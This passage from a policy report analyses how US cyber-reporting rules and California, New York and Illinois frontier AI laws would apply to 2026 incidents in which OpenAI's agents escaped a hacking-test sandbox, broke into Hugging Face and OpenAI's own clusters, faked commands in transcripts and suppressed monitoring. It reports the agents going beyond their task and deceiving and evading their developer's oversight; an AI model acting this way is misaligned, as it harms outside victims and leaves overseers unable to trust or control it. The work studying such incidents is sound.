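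The FTC also has a power that suits these cases better than its consumer-protection inquiry. Under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, it can order companies to answer questions for a general study, without suspecting them of wrongdoing, and publish the results apart from trade secrets. It used this power in 2024 to study OpenAI's and Anthropic's partnerships with cloud companies, and released a staff report in January 2025. With a similar order, it could ask every frontier developer how many intrusions it had found and whom it had told. If the commission were willing, this would be the executive branch's quickest way to get a public account of the whole industry.

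The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Commerce Department, knows the most about frontier models. It tests them with their developers' consent but has no power to demand records or enter a laboratory. It could do what METR did, with more staff and perhaps access to classified information, but like METR it would need an invitation. A bipartisan draft bill would establish the center in law and have it certify private auditors, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

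CISA's strength is in helping organisations that have suffered a break-in, and most of that help is voluntary. Congress gave it subpoena power in 2022 for covered entities that fail to report incidents they have experienced. *Quo iisti CSRB?* (Rosenzweig, 2026) noted in November that the agency had lacked a leader since January 2025 and that the latest nominee faced serious opposition in the Senate. Sean Cairncross, who had warned against regulation in August, lost his job as national cyber director in November. The White House has, however, lifted CISA's hiring limits and plans to add 200 "mission-critical" staff and then 400 or more others, an official told Townhall (*How the White House Is Leveling Up Cybersecurity Efforts*, 2026).

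### Boards that look for causes

The bodies that can compel records mostly use that power to find violations, which gives companies a reason to say as little as possible. Aviation addresses this problem by having an agency that does not impose penalties investigate causes.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States, along with major accidents in other forms of transport. Congress separated it from the Department of Transportation in the 1970s so that it could criticise the officials who write the safety rules. The board can subpoena records and inspect wreckage. It brings in engineers from the airline and the manufacturer, who know the equipment best, but it directs their work and excludes the companies' lawyers and insurers. It then publishes a finding of probable cause with recommendations, which are not binding, though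 the Department of Transportation must respond to those addressed to it. Federal law bars the use of the board's reports in lawsuits for damages, which makes it easier for companies to be candid. If the attorney general concludes that a crash may have been a deliberate crime, the FBI takes over.

Most of this would work well for intrusions by AI models, which resemble accidents more than crimes because no person intended them. METR relied on OpenAI's researchers much as the NTSB relies on an airline's engineers, except that OpenAI set the limits on METR's work.

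The United States has already tried a weaker version for cybersecurity. President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2021, and its first members, from government and industry, started in February 2022. It completed three reviews: of a flaw in the widely used Log4j software, of the Lapsus$ hacking group, and of a Chinese intrusion into Microsoft's email service. In the Microsoft review, the board found that the intrusion was preventable, called the company's security culture inadequate and noted that a customer had discovered the intrusion first. *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?* (Greene, 2025) recounts that Microsoft's chief executive then told all staff to put security ahead of other priorities. Few government reports get that kind of response, but Greene is not a neutral judge of the board, since he helped to design it and later served on it.

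The board had no subpoena power. Microsoft cooperated, and as a major government supplier it had good reason to, but a frontier developer with less to lose might have refused. Greene wants the board to have a limited power to compel cooperation, subject to approval by officials outside the board, and expects that the existence of this power would usually be enough to get companies to cooperate.

He thinks the board's lack of independence was perhaps the biggest mistake in its design. The board reported through CISA, and companies came to see it as part of that agency. During the response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign against American telephone networks, some victims feared that anything they told CISA would reach the board, and they were more comfortable talking to the FBI. A board for AI incidents would face the same problem if it sat inside an agency that also helps victims or tests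 models for their developers.

In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed all the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board while its Salt Typhoon review was under way. The dismissal memo, quoted in SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board*, cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources". The Department of Homeland Security had drafted *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023) to establish the board in law, but it was still based on an executive order when the members were dismissed. *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* (Hanson, 2026) reports that the board was still empty in November 2026.

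A revived board might not take the Hugging Face case. Its remit covers "significant cyber incidents", which the government defines by likely harm to national security, the economy or public confidence. The definition does not require a human attacker, so a breach by an AI agent could qualify. But the damage at Hugging Face was limited, and Greene would reserve the board for incidents with actual or potential major, systemic effects. Potential harm is the better argument for including the case, since similar agents could reach a hospital or a bank by the same means.

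Greene would also have the board wait until an incident is over, to avoid distracting responders. That is sensible for a foreign hacking campaign. But when the main evidence is a developer's logs, the board would need to order their preservation on the first day, even if its review began months later. The board would also have trouble finding members. The old board's experts often had to step aside because of ties to the companies under review, and fewer people understand frontier models, and they tend to have closer ties to the developers. Greene's suggestion of temporary voting members for each case would help a little.

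Two bills would create a successor. In September Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, proposed an independent Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations with subpoena power. On 17 November Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act, which would set up a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, reported that the bill came amid a series of technology outages that month. The ROOT CAUSE Act would place the new board inside CISA, repeating the mistake that Greene most regrets. Markey's design is closer to the NTSB.

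Both bills lapse if Congress does not pass them by 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. The executive order that established the old board was still in force when Greene wrote in September 2025, and it allows the administration to appoint new members without asking Congress.

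## United States cyber incident-reporting rules applied to AI developers

Investigators can't examine a break-in until someone reports it, and the general US cyber rules mostly place that duty on the victim. Hugging Face, the victim of the July break-in, would probably have had to report it under the broadest of these rules if that rule had been in force. None of the rules required OpenAI to report what its agents did to Hugging Face. At most, OpenAI had to report the damage to its own computers.

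### A federal law still waiting for its rule

The broadest of these rules comes from the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). Under the Act, covered entities must report an incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. But Congress left CISA to decide which organisations and incidents the law covers, and these duties don't begin until the agency issues a final rule.

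CISA published its draft rule, *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024), in April 2024. The agency missed its legal deadline of October 2025 and a later target of May 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US* (2026). It also missed a September target, but sent a final version to the White House for review on 1 October. The review was still pending on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026).

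The law firm Wiley noted in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* that the government had not released the rule's text. Reviews of this kind can take up to 90 days, according to Fein, Skeath and Leslie's *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026), so this one could last until the end of December. The National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected effective date.

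CIRCIA therefore did not require anyone to report anything in July 2026. Companies could still report voluntarily, and on 9 November CISA introduced a more detailed form for voluntary reports. Companies use it to indicate whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider threat. A developer whose own model had broken into its servers might be unsure which to choose.

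The proposed rule is still the best guide to what the final rule will require. At public meetings in June 2026, many participants asked CISA to narrow it. Officials repeatedly asked them for specific wording but committed to no changes. Fein and colleagues don't expect the requirements to change substantially.

### Who would have to report

The proposal would cover organisations in 16 critical infrastructure sectors, including information technology, if they exceed the small-business size limit for their industry or meet one of several sector-specific criteria. A security executive quoted by Infosecurity Magazine put the total at about 316,000 organisations.

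OpenAI would almost certainly be a covered entity. Fisher Phillips' *Silicon Valley Snapshot on Looming Cybersecurity Reporting Rules* gives the example of an AI developer in a research category where the size limit is 1,000 employees. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have more than that. The rule would also cover any company that knowingly provides information technology to the federal government, whatever its size. OpenAI does, so it would probably remain covered even if CISA dropped the size test, as many participants in the June meetings wanted.

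Hugging Face is much smaller. Its revenue limit would be $40 million if it counted as a cloud provider and $34 million as a software developer. Its size might not matter, because the rule would also cover companies that maintain software with direct or privileged access to computing resources. Hugging Face maintains widely used software for running AI models, so the rule would probably cover it.

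An industry group complained in 2024 that such broad criteria could cover companies that are not really critical infrastructure. That breadth is helpful for intrusions by AI models, because the agents' targets were not limited to power stations and banks. Many of the known victims would still have no duty to report, including the volunteers behind a small German wiki and the teacher who built a chemistry wiki.

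### Hugging Face as the victim

A covered entity would have to report a cyber incident that had at least one of four effects:

- **Loss of security:** "a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability" of its information systems or network.
- **Danger to operations:** "a serious impact on the safety and resiliency" of its operational systems and processes.
- **Disruption:** interference with its ability to do business or deliver goods and services.
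- **Access through a supplier:** unauthorised access that came through a compromised cloud, managed service or data-hosting provider, or through a compromise of its supply chain.

CISA reads the statute as covering only incidents that caused actual harm, so blocked phishing emails and failed attempts to get into a system would not usually count. Most near misses would therefore go unreported.

The Hugging Face incident fairly clearly meets the test for loss of security, and meeting one test is enough. CISA says that even brief access to a high-value target, such as privileged credentials, could be substantial, and OpenAI's agents collected credentials and gained administrative access to several clusters. The other tests fit less well. The published accounts describe no long outage at Hugging Face and nothing like the chemical releases or failed emergency calls that CISA gives as examples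 of danger to operations. The agents did work from a Modal customer's application, but Modal says that nobody compromised its own platform.

Hugging Face would not have needed to know that the intruder was an AI model for the reporting duty to apply. The proposed definition covers the first three effects "regardless of cause", and CISA deliberately avoided tying the duty to particular methods of attack. The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems until 13 July. If the company reasonably believed by then that a serious incident had occurred, its report would have been due by 16 July, the day it told the public. The 24-hour deadline would not have applied, because the agents were trying to pass a test and made no demand for money.

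The rule asks for identifying information about whoever the victim reasonably believes was responsible, but Hugging Face didn't yet know this when that first report would have been due. CISA's proposal asks only for available information and requires prompt updates when substantial new information emerges. Hugging Face would therefore have had to file an update after OpenAI identified its models on 20 July, and the government would have learned of OpenAI's role from the victim unless OpenAI had already volunteered it.

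The test for access through a supplier would matter more for the security firm whose scanner installed Claude Mythos 5's malicious package from PyPI. CISA gives a similar example in which a company's systems automatically download a tampered software update that lets an intruder in. The company would have to report the intrusion even without evidence of stolen data. If the security firm is a covered entity and knew about its intrusion, it would probably have had to report it too.

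### OpenAI as the source

CIRCIA applies to an incident "experienced by a covered entity", and all four tests concern the covered entity's own systems, operations or information. CISA's explanation makes it hard to argue that OpenAI "experienced" the July incident merely by being involved in it.

The agency considered a similar problem, in which an intruder compromises a cloud provider and harms the provider's customers. It concluded that harm to customers alone would not require the provider to report. The provider would have to report only if it was a covered entity and suffered one of the four effects itself. This could happen indirectly, if so many customers were in trouble that the provider's own business suffered.

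If a cloud company doesn't have to report damage to its own customers, OpenAI can hardly have a duty to report damage to Hugging Face, which it was not supplying. OpenAI's lawyers could safely have advised that this harm alone created no duty under CIRCIA, even with the rule in force.

### The damage to OpenAI's own systems

OpenAI's agents also broke into OpenAI, and the argument for a duty to report is much stronger in that case. CISA would probably regard their takeover of a research cluster on 19 July as a substantial loss of security. The cluster's use for research wouldn't exempt it, because the agency rejected suggestions to limit reporting to critical systems. The report would have been due on 22 July, three days after the alert and a day after OpenAI's public statement.

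If the signs of compromise that responders found on the package server on 5 July were enough to start CIRCIA's reporting period, the report would have been due on 8 July, three days before the agents first obtained internal information from Hugging Face. That report could have alerted the government before the worst of the break-in.

That argument is weaker than the one about the research cluster. OpenAI took the server offline and rebuilt it quickly, and CISA would not usually count short-term unavailability of a business system as a substantial incident. But the agents had kept administrator control for more than a week, and CISA says that persistent access by an unauthorised third party would typically be substantial. Even a prompt report might not have protected Hugging Face, because on 8 July neither OpenAI nor anyone reading its report would have known where the agents were going next.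 But CISA could have warned other companies that used the same server software.

OpenAI could reply that its agents were its own software, running on its own machines, rather than an unauthorised third party. The proposed rule covers only events that happen "without lawful authority", and a malfunction on the owner's own computer is not obviously unlawful. However, CISA says that a company might have to report an incident in which weak access controls let an unauthorised employee gain administrative access, if the damage is serious enough. An agent that exploits security flaws to get access its developer meant to deny is more like that employee than like a crashed program. But none of CISA's listed examples deals with a company's own AI model, so it is unclear whether the rule would cover such an incident.

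The other reply is that the incident was part of an authorised test. The rule would exclude an incident "perpetrated in good faith by an entity in response to a specific request" from the system's owner or operator. CISA applies this exclusion to penetration tests, in which a company pays specialists to try to break in, even when a test accidentally causes real damage. OpenAI owned the research systems and had asked for a hacking test.

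CISA goes further in another example, where a service provider authorises a test of its own systems and the test goes wrong, causing an outage for its customers. Neither the provider nor the customers would have to report. Someone could stretch that example to cover what happened in July and argue that even Hugging Face had no duty to report, although it had never agreed to any test.

Exempting these intrusions from reporting would be perverse, and it isn't the best reading of the exclusion. OpenAI asked its agents to solve ExploitGym's challenges, not to take over the package server, the research cluster or Hugging Face, so "specific request" should not cover any of those takeovers. CISA also generally expects good-faith researchers to stop once they have demonstrated a flaw, and these agents continued. Still, a cautious company could use the exclusion to justify not reporting. The final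 rule could prevent this with a sentence limiting the exclusion to systems whose owners agreed to the testing.

OpenAI's response to the incident also supports a duty to report. CISA says that disruption still counts when a company causes it by shutting down its own systems to contain a malicious incident. OpenAI stopped its tests, rebuilt the cluster and paused some of its training. But its products kept running, and it paused training partly to make future training safer, so this argument adds only a little to the one about the cluster.

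If these arguments succeed, CIRCIA would have covered OpenAI largely because its models happened to attack its own systems first. Anthropic's published accounts describe no comparable damage to Anthropic's systems. A misconfiguration had left its test environments connected to the internet, so its models could get online without attacking Anthropic. Under the proposed rule, a developer may therefore have something to report if its agents break out of a sandbox, but probably not if it leaves the sandbox open, even though the harm to outsiders could be identical and the containment is arguably worse in the second case.

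### What a report would contain, and what protects it

Under the proposal, a report on OpenAI's research cluster would have given the government useful technical information, including the affected systems, the relevant dates, the flaws the intruder exploited, its methods, the defences in place and the company's response. Information about the responsible "actor" might include the model's name, and details of the compromised system's communications with other systems might reveal the connection to Hugging Face.

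But the listed contents don't include the task the model was working on, the safeguards its developer had switched off, or the other organisations it attacked. CISA could add questions about these to its online form. Otherwise, a developer could submit a complete report about its own servers while disclosing very little about the part of the incident that mattered most to everyone else.

The duty to keep records might be more valuable than the report. A covered entity would have to start preserving logs, forensic images and other evidence when it first reasonably believes a reportable incident occurred, and keep them for at least two years after its latest required report. Records of the agents' written reasoning should count, since the evidence to be preserved includes information that helps explain how an intruder got in. If this duty had applied from 5 July, some of the missing logs of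 the agents' activity might have been kept, though a company doesn't have to create records it never had.

Companies that report would get substantial protection. Fein and colleagues list an exemption from freedom of information requests, a guarantee that reporting doesn't waive legal privilege, and a ban on regulatory enforcement based on the report's contents. Cooley's *CISA Opens Notice and Comment Process on CIRCIA Draft Regulations* explains that the ban covers information an agency obtains solely through a CIRCIA report. A company that must also report to its stock market regulator or the Defense Department may therefore benefit less, because those bodies already have many of the same facts.

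Such overlaps will probably be common. The act lets a company report once if another federal agency already requires substantially similar information on a similar timetable and has an agreement to share it with CISA. But the proposed rule identified no existing requirement that would qualify.

A company that stays silent would lose the protections. If CISA has reason to believe, even from press coverage alone, that a covered entity failed to report, it can ask the entity for information. If it gets no adequate answer within 72 hours, CISA can issue a subpoena and ask the attorney general to enforce it in court. It can also pass what it obtains by subpoena to prosecutors and regulators, which it generally can't do with a voluntary answer.

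This arrangement is sensible because it treats a company that reports an incident better than one that hides it. However, CISA can use this power only when it suspects that a company failed to report an incident it experienced or a ransom it paid. CISA could have used the power to ask about OpenAI's research cluster, but would have had no clear basis for demanding records about Hugging Face.

### Listed companies and the SEC

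The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the American stock markets, already requires listed companies to report some cybersecurity incidents. Under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, a company must publish a notice of any cybersecurity incident it judges to be material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* gives the deadline as four days from that judgement, which the SEC counts in business days.

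Neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI had listed shares in July, so the rule did not apply to them. If Hugging Face had been listed, it might well have had to file, because its business depends on customers trusting it with their models and data, and an intruder had gained administrative access to much of its infrastructure.

OpenAI's position under the SEC's rules would have been similar to its position under CIRCIA. The SEC's definition covers events that occur on or through a company's own information systems and endanger those systems or the information on them. The compromise of the research cluster would qualify, and OpenAI would then have to decide whether it was material. The halt to training might make it material. The harm to Hugging Face would matter mainly through its consequences for OpenAI, such as lawsuits or lost customers.

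Anthropic has had to consider this rule since it listed its shares in November 2026. It had already disclosed its four intrusions by then, and similar intrusions in future might not require a filing. A break-in at one small outside company that does not damage Anthropic's own systems falls outside the ordinary meaning of the definition, and it would seldom affect the finances of a company as large as Anthropic.

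Google's parent company and Meta were already publicly traded when their models entered other companies' systems, yet the public learned of both cases through the press. This suggests that neither company thought the rule required a prompt filing.

In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) propose using the SEC's 2023 cyber rule as a model, and ask which risk events in AI systems are already important enough to investors to warrant immediate disclosure. One advantage of this approach is that a Form 8-K is public, while a CIRCIA report is confidential. But investors' interests are a poor measure of how much an intrusion matters to others. An AI model could seriously harm a small company without affecting the developer's share price, and the developer would decide whether to disclose the incident.

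### Personal data and state breach laws

Every state requires organisations to tell people when an intruder obtains certain kinds of personal information about them, such as Social Security numbers or bank account details. Deadlines and definitions vary. Many of these laws refer to data obtained by an unauthorised "person", so a company could argue that they don't cover data obtained by an AI agent. A court would probably be unsympathetic to a company that used this argument to avoid warning its customers.

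Hugging Face's account suggests that it owed few such notices, if any, because the only customer content it reported the agents accessing appears to relate to hacking tests. Stolen login details could still require notice in states that protect a username and password together.

Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* asks when a breach caused by a company's AI system triggers these laws but does not settle the question. The laws generally require the organisation that owns or licenses the data to notify the people affected. A company that holds data for someone else usually has to tell the owner. OpenAI was in neither position with Hugging Face's data, so it probably had no duty to notify, even though its agents had copied some of that data into public datasets.

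In one of Anthropic's cases, Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded user data in bulk from a real company. If the data included protected information, these laws would have required the company to notify its users, but it could do so only if it knew about the breach. Whether users received the warning they were legally owed could therefore depend on Anthropic telling the company, which these laws probably didn't require it to do.

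### Defence contractors

A clause in many Defense Department contracts requires companies to report cyber incidents to the department within 72 hours. The clause covers incidents that affect protected defense information, the systems that hold it, or a contractor's ability to provide critical support to the military. About 72,000 contractors and subcontractors report under it, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

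Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the clause applied to the July incident. Hugging Face has described no loss of defence information. OpenAI works for the Defense Department, but it says the incident did not affect customer data. If a developer kept defence information on a research system that its agents broke into, it might have to report the break-in, but again because of the damage to its own systems. The clause would also make a contractor of any size automatically subject to CIRCIA.

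A wider rule on incident reporting by federal contractors may follow. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Expects Final CIRCIA Rule in September* (2026) reported that the government had projected a final version for September 2026, three years after proposing it. Such a rule could quickly reach developers that sell to civilian agencies, but only if it covered harm to outsiders as well as to the contractor or the government.

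### Why the federal hacking law doesn't fill the gap

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes hacking a crime and lets some victims sue, but it does not require anyone to report an intrusion. If anything, fear of prosecution gives a company a reason not to report one.

The act is also hard to apply to these facts because it depends on human intent. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) suggests relying on a provision on recklessness instead. It argues that a company acts recklessly if it switches off a powerful model's safeguards, tells the model to exploit software flaws and leaves it some connection to the outside world.

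The provision is difficult to apply because it requires that someone "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization," even if they cause the resulting damage only recklessly. Nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended any access to Hugging Face.

The two court cases that Cohen and colleagues cite don't solve this, because in both a person or company meant to reach the computers in question. In one, the creator of a self-replicating program designed it to get into other people's machines, and it spread across university, government and military computers. In the other, the carmaker Porsche deliberately sent a customer's vehicle a software update that had unintended effects.

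President Trump ordered prosecutors in June 2026 to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers illegally. An executive order can change which cases prosecutors pursue but not what the statute prohibits, so Cohen and colleagues go too far when they write that companies may now face liability that didn't exist a few months earlier. Their practical advice is better. To defend against claims of recklessness, they recommend that a company record who approved each decision to reduce safeguards, what risks the approvers considered and what containment they relied on. These records would also be very useful to an investigator.

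### The rules side by side

The CIRCIA entries below apply the 2024 proposal as if it had been in force in July 2026.

| Rule | Reporter | Trigger | Clock | Result on the July facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA | Covered entity that experiences the incident | Actual harm that meets one of four impact tests | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours from a ransom payment | Hugging Face: probably yes. OpenAI: no for the harm to Hugging Face, but arguably yes for its own research cluster |
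| SEC Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | Listed company | Cybersecurity incident that the company judges material | Four business days from that judgement | No duty, because neither company had listed shares |
| State breach laws | Organisation that owns or holds the data | Intruder obtains protected personal information | Varies by state | Hugging Face: probably no. OpenAI: probably no |
| Defence contractor clause | Contractor or subcontractor | Incident affecting defence information or critical support | 72 hours | No sign of a duty for either company |
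| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Nobody | None; the act punishes intentional unauthorised access | None | No duty to report |

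## State frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois

Unlike the federal cyber rules, the laws in California, New York and Illinois put the duty to report incidents on the developer. OpenAI therefore had a state office it could report to in July 2026, but it probably wasn't required to report, because the three states define a reportable incident mostly by whether someone was killed or injured.

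### Who reports, and what happens to the report

California's law came first and is the model for the other two. The law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), took effect on 1 January 2026. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), any company that has trained, or started to train, a model above the computing threshold must report critical safety incidents. Companies with group revenue above $500 million in the previous year count as "large" and must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must send the state summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally.

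A developer must report an incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The report is very short: it gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The developer may amend the report if it learns more but doesn't have to. OpenAI's public statement of 21 July probably contained more information than the state would have received in this report.

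Members of the public can also file reports through the same confidential portal, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Hugging Face could have filed one when it announced the break-in, though it couldn't have said whose model was responsible. Cal OES must review reports from developers but doesn't have to review reports from anyone else.

Cal OES and the attorney general may pass reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, after weighing risks to trade secrets and security. The public gets only an anonymised yearly summary, which Cal OES doesn't have to start producing until January 2027.

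A large developer that fails to report faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. For a company just above the revenue threshold, each penalty is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also report, but the act sets no penalty if they fail to do so.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, has a stricter reporting deadline and stricter penalties. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it occurred, and penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it could not have applied to the July break-in.

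Arnold and Llerena write that Illinois's SB 315 defines a critical safety incident exactly as the California and New York laws do. Any gap in that definition therefore exists in all three states. Arnold and Llerena also write that existing laws require little more than a date and a brief summary.

### Injury, mass harm and loss of control

The definition covers four kinds of event:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
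- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this behaviour, and in a manner that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

All four require a frontier model. GPT-5.6 Sol is presumably one, and the research model that did most of the damage probably is too, since OpenAI says the two are comparable in scale. But OpenAI has not published how much computing power it used to train either.

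The provision on model weights is the easiest to rule out, because nothing in the published accounts suggests that OpenAI's agents copied or changed any weights, and nobody was hurt. The injury requirement also means that if a foreign government stole the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would have no duty under this provision to tell California unless the theft led to someone's injury. SB 53's whistleblower protections use a broader version that also covers thefts of weights that damage property, but that version only helps determine which employees the act protects and doesn't affect what the company must report.

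SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk by the model's conduct and the scale of the harm. Three kinds of conduct count. The first is expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second is acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or to do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The third is evading the control of the developer or user. The conduct of OpenAI's agents fits both the second and third kinds, since they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful oversight and evaded their developer's control.

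The Hugging Face incident was far below the act's threshold. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. A collapse in Hugging Face's value would not have counted, because the act excludes losses of equity.

Most people would say that OpenAI lost control of its models in July. SB 53 doesn't define loss of control, but the incident would not have qualified under any definition, because the law counts loss of control only if it causes death or injury, and nobody died or was injured.

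As Arnold and Llerena persuasively argue, these provisions have the same flaw. The state would hear about a disaster from the news anyway, but it would not hear about the smaller failures that might have warned of one.

### Deception of the developer

The remaining category, deception, is the only one that doesn't require anyone to have been harmed. Arnold and Llerena divide it into three elements and find some doubt about each.

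They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, since the agents got around its restrictions and then tried to pass its test with stolen information. But they also thought the agents might have more innocently used every means available to solve the task. Deception usually involves hiding something, and in July nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

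California's law excludes only evaluations designed to elicit deception that subverts a developer's controls. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but that evaluation, ExploitGym, was designed to measure hacking. The same article mentions a test that comes closer to the exclusion. In April, a researcher challenged an early version of Anthropic's Mythos to break out of an isolated system and send a message, which it did. If the model had tricked its overseers along the way, Anthropic could have argued that it was testing for that kind of deception. OpenAI can't easily say the same about agents that it had put in a sandbox and expected to stay there. Arnold and Llerena also think this element is arguably met.

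Arnold and Llerena consider increased catastrophic risk the hardest element to satisfy. Better hacking skills make a model more dangerous, but so do most improvements in AI. The July break-in caused limited financial harm and no injuries, which they consider far short of the mass casualties or billion-dollar losses the statute is meant to address.

### The best argument that OpenAI had to report

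In August, a month after Arnold and Llerena wrote, METR's review found that agents had faked commands in at least 96 transcripts, which strengthened the case for a duty to report. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, published by the research group Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), lists the faked commands among the signs that the incident was serious.

The statute covers deceptive techniques used against the developer "to subvert the controls or monitoring", so the purpose of the deception matters, whether or not it works. OpenAI could reply that the fakes METR noticed were small tests meant to fool an automated scorer, which doesn't seem to have existed, and not people. That would be only a partial answer, because an automated check that OpenAI runs on its own agents would be part of its monitoring. If the agents believed the check existed and practised falsifying the record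 it would read, they were practising deceiving their developer.

The argument on catastrophic risk starts from the provision's wording, which requires only that the model's behaviour demonstrate a greater risk, not that the catastrophe has happened. Before July, OpenAI was relying on the sandbox to contain agents whose other safeguards it had reduced. Afterwards it knew that agents could escape, work together in large numbers, break into a real company and tamper with the records of their actions. The tampering matters because a developer that can't trust its transcripts may not notice the next attack until it has spread to a hospital or a power company. OpenAI also acted as though its view of the risk had changed, shutting down a whole family of models and pausing some of its training.

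SB 53 lists hacking and loss of control among the dangers that concerned lawmakers, and states that prompt reports let the government respond when dangerous capabilities emerge. It also instructs courts to interpret the act liberally to achieve its purposes. A court that followed this instruction would be reluctant to conclude that the year's best-known loss of control gave California no information about catastrophic risk.

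This argument is reasonable but would probably fail, because the link between the deception and the risk is weak. The statute requires the deception itself to occur in a manner that demonstrates the greater risk, but the July events were alarming mainly because of the hacking. A few faked commands are weak evidence of danger to 50 people. A developer could take legal advice and decide in good faith not to report. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the state itself said that the hack didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

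The argument also depends on facts that took weeks to find. If OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, when it compared evidence with Hugging Face, a report would have been due by 4 August. By then, METR's reviewers had visited OpenAI's offices only once. Arnold and Llerena object that the law makes companies settle contested questions about deception and risk before they report, even though reports are meant to help answer those questions.

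The other intrusions of 2026 fit even less well. The deception category would not cover Anthropic's four cases, because the company found no attempt to conceal evidence in them, although one of its models had deleted a company's records. In the UK government's test, Mythos 5 lied repeatedly, but to strangers on the internet and not to Anthropic. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) mentions a better candidate, OpenAI's report in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. This directly concerns the developer's control over its models, but whether the agents used deception to do it, and whether this demonstrated a greater catastrophic risk, would still be open to argument.

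### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the suit accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law. Bonta called the attack the predictable result of a culture that put growth ahead of safety, and "only one of 80 known incidents". OpenAI said the suit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

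The state can seek far more under these older laws than under SB 53. According to the Associated Press, Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct he alleges was risky. SB 53 limits penalties to $1 million per violation.

OpenAI could still have violated SB 53 even if it had nothing to report. A large developer's published framework must describe how the company handles the risk that a model used internally will get around oversight, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if the company doesn't follow its framework. But such a case would depend on what OpenAI had promised in its own framework, so a company that promised less would be harder to penalize.

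### OpenAI's request and Newsom's order

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but on 21 August 2026 its global affairs team asked California in a LinkedIn post to make the law stricter. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI wanted the law to require developers to monitor new models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems or reaching confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. The monitoring request fits what went wrong in July quite well, since OpenAI had automated monitors but was not running them on the tests that led to the break-in.

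Four weeks later, on 18 September, Newsom signed an order telling a state agency to recommend changes to the law by 16 November. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) asked about four in particular:

- placing independent verification organisations, which are outside bodies that assess AI models for safety risks, inside large developers' labs to carry out regular audits;
- having those bodies check the safety documents that developers must file;
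- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models;
- extending critical safety incidents to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including those that large developers had recently reported.

A governor can't rewrite a statute by order, so the order only called for recommendations on the new definition. It was still a significant admission, because the governor who signed the law was saying, less than nine months after it took effect, that it should have covered the summer's events.

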